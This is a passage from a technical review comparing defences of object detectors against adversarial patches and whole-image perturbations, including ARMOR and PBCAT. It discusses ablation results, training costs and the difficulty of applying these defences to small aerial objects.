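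They also compared ARMOR with three defences that leave the fine-tuned detector unchanged. Randomized smoothing combines predictions from many noisy copies of the image, PAD finds and masks patches, and SHIELD compresses the image as a JPEG. The alternatives, including plain fine-tuning, had a mean confidence between 0.31 and 0.48 under the transfer attack and between 0.14 and 0.30 under the defence-aware attack. The patch used against the three defences was made with the fine-tuned detector alone and did not account for smoothing, masking or compression. The defences still failed, and a properly adaptive attack should only widen ARMOR's lead.

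ARMOR's 0.62 depends on the details of the attack. It fell to 0.52 when the attack lowered the average detection score instead of the highest one, and to 0.48, just below the usual cut-off, when the search started from a random patch instead of the transfer patch. Wang and colleagues don't report an attack that combines these changes, so a determined attacker might lower it further.

The simulated weather alone accounts for nearly all of the gain in AP, unlike the gain in confidence. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning raised AP under the defence-aware attack from 0.27 to 0.95, but raised mean confidence only from 0.11 to 0.14. At an AP of 0.95, the detector still ranks nearly all the patched cars above everything else in the image, so it would find most of them with a much lower confidence cut-off.

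On this street, ARMOR thus mainly helps by keeping the confidence of cars above a fixed cut-off. This is useful because an operator can't easily retune the cut-off for an attack nobody has noticed. But the 63 test images come from the end of the same video as the training images and show the same street, so the test doesn't cover new or busier scenes. There, cars with a confidence of 0.14 would rank among many more false alarms, and the AP of ordinary fine-tuning might fall much further than ARMOR's.

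### Why small changes to every pixel don't prepare a detector for patches

ARMOR trains on patches and never faces a faint perturbation of the whole image, while the DIOR method trains on faint perturbations and reports no results for patches. Robustness to one need not carry over to the other, and the linear model from the airfield example shows why. In that model, a perturbation of every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ lowers the score by at most $\epsilon\sum_{i\in F}|w_i|$. A patch that covers the pixels $M$ and changes them by up to $\beta$ lowers it by at most

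$$\beta\sum_{i\in M}|w_i|$$

If $\epsilon$ is 4/255 and $\beta$ is 64/255, the patch does more damage than the pixel-wide attack when the pixels under it carry more than one sixteenth of the total weight. Training against the pixel-wide attack tends to reduce that total but does not penalize concentrating it in a few pixels. In a linear model, this training acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which tends to leave a few large weights and push the rest towards zero. A detector could keep the penalty low by relying on a few high-contrast details, such as an aircraft's engines, which a single patch might cover.

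Deep networks are not linear, and in practice pixel-wide training gives some protection against patches, though not reliably. PBCAT, from Li and colleagues, trains against both at once by adding the two kinds of perturbation:

$$\delta = \delta_p \odot M + \delta_g$$

where $\delta_g$ is the faint change to the whole image and $\delta_p$ is the stronger patch, limited to the pixels that the mask $M$ selects. The table shows how much each ingredient contributes for Faster R-CNN, with AP50 under the patch and the two clothing patterns from the earlier tests on people.

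| Perturbations used in training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image only (recipe of Li, Chen and Hu) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and whole image | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected pieces and whole image (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone was useless even against patches, since an undefended detector scores 37.3. Adding the whole-image perturbation fixed that, but the combination did worse against both clothing patterns than the whole-image perturbation by itself. The gain on clothing came from the last step, choosing half of the 64 pieces by their gradients. Choosing half of them at random gave only 14.2 against AdvTexture. (PBCAT's own score there is 60.2 in the main comparison and 63.3 in the ablation.)

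Training with bigger patches would be a more direct way to prepare a detector for clothing that covers most of a person. Li and colleagues tried this with squares divided into 16 pieces. Doubling the side of the square lowered AP50 from 78.3 to 63.4 against the patch and from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture. They suggest that a large, strong patch leaves the detector little of the object to learn from. A faint perturbation can cover everything and still leave the object recognisable.

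### Many boxes and small objects

PBCAT also had to solve problems that don't arise when training classifiers against patches. A patch at a fixed position in every box would reveal where the box is, and the detector could learn to locate the patch instead of the object. Li and colleagues therefore place the patch at a random position inside the box. They also leave each object unpatched half the time, to preserve accuracy on ordinary objects.

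ARMOR puts its patches at the centre of the box, which is also roughly where the attacker's roof patches go. Its detector might treat any patch as a sign of a car, which would raise its confidence under attack. The available results don't suggest a strong effect, because confidence is slightly lower with a random patch (0.87) than without one (0.92). Putting patches on empty road and counting the false alarms would be a better check.

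PBCAT also differs from earlier methods of patch training in the computation it needs. Those methods search for the most damaging patch position on a classifier's single object. One of them tries $t$ positions and then runs $k$ attack steps, so adapting it to an image with $n$ objects would take $n(t+k)$ passes through the network for every update. With 40 aircraft, ten positions and ten steps, it would take 800 passes. PBCAT takes the gradients for all the objects from a single pass. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for whole-image perturbations alone.

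Li and colleagues tested PBCAT only on COCO and on everyday and synthetic images of people. On COCO, it raised AP50 from 30.7 to 37.8 when every object had a small adversarial patch on it. Aerial objects may be too small for PBCAT in its present form. Its patch is 40% as wide as a square bounding box, so on an aircraft 16 pixels wide the patch would be about 6 pixels wide. That is roughly 40 pixels in total, too few for PBCAT to divide into 64 pieces.

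The box must be at least 20 pixels wide for each piece to cover a full pixel. In the photographs, treating every pixel as its own piece lowered AP50 from 60.2 to 20.4 against AdvTexture and from 77.6 to 67.4 against the patch, but raised it slightly against AdvCaT. More than half of the objects in DOTA are only 10 to 50 pixels high. Developers could use fewer pieces or enlarge the images first, but neither change has been tried on these objects.
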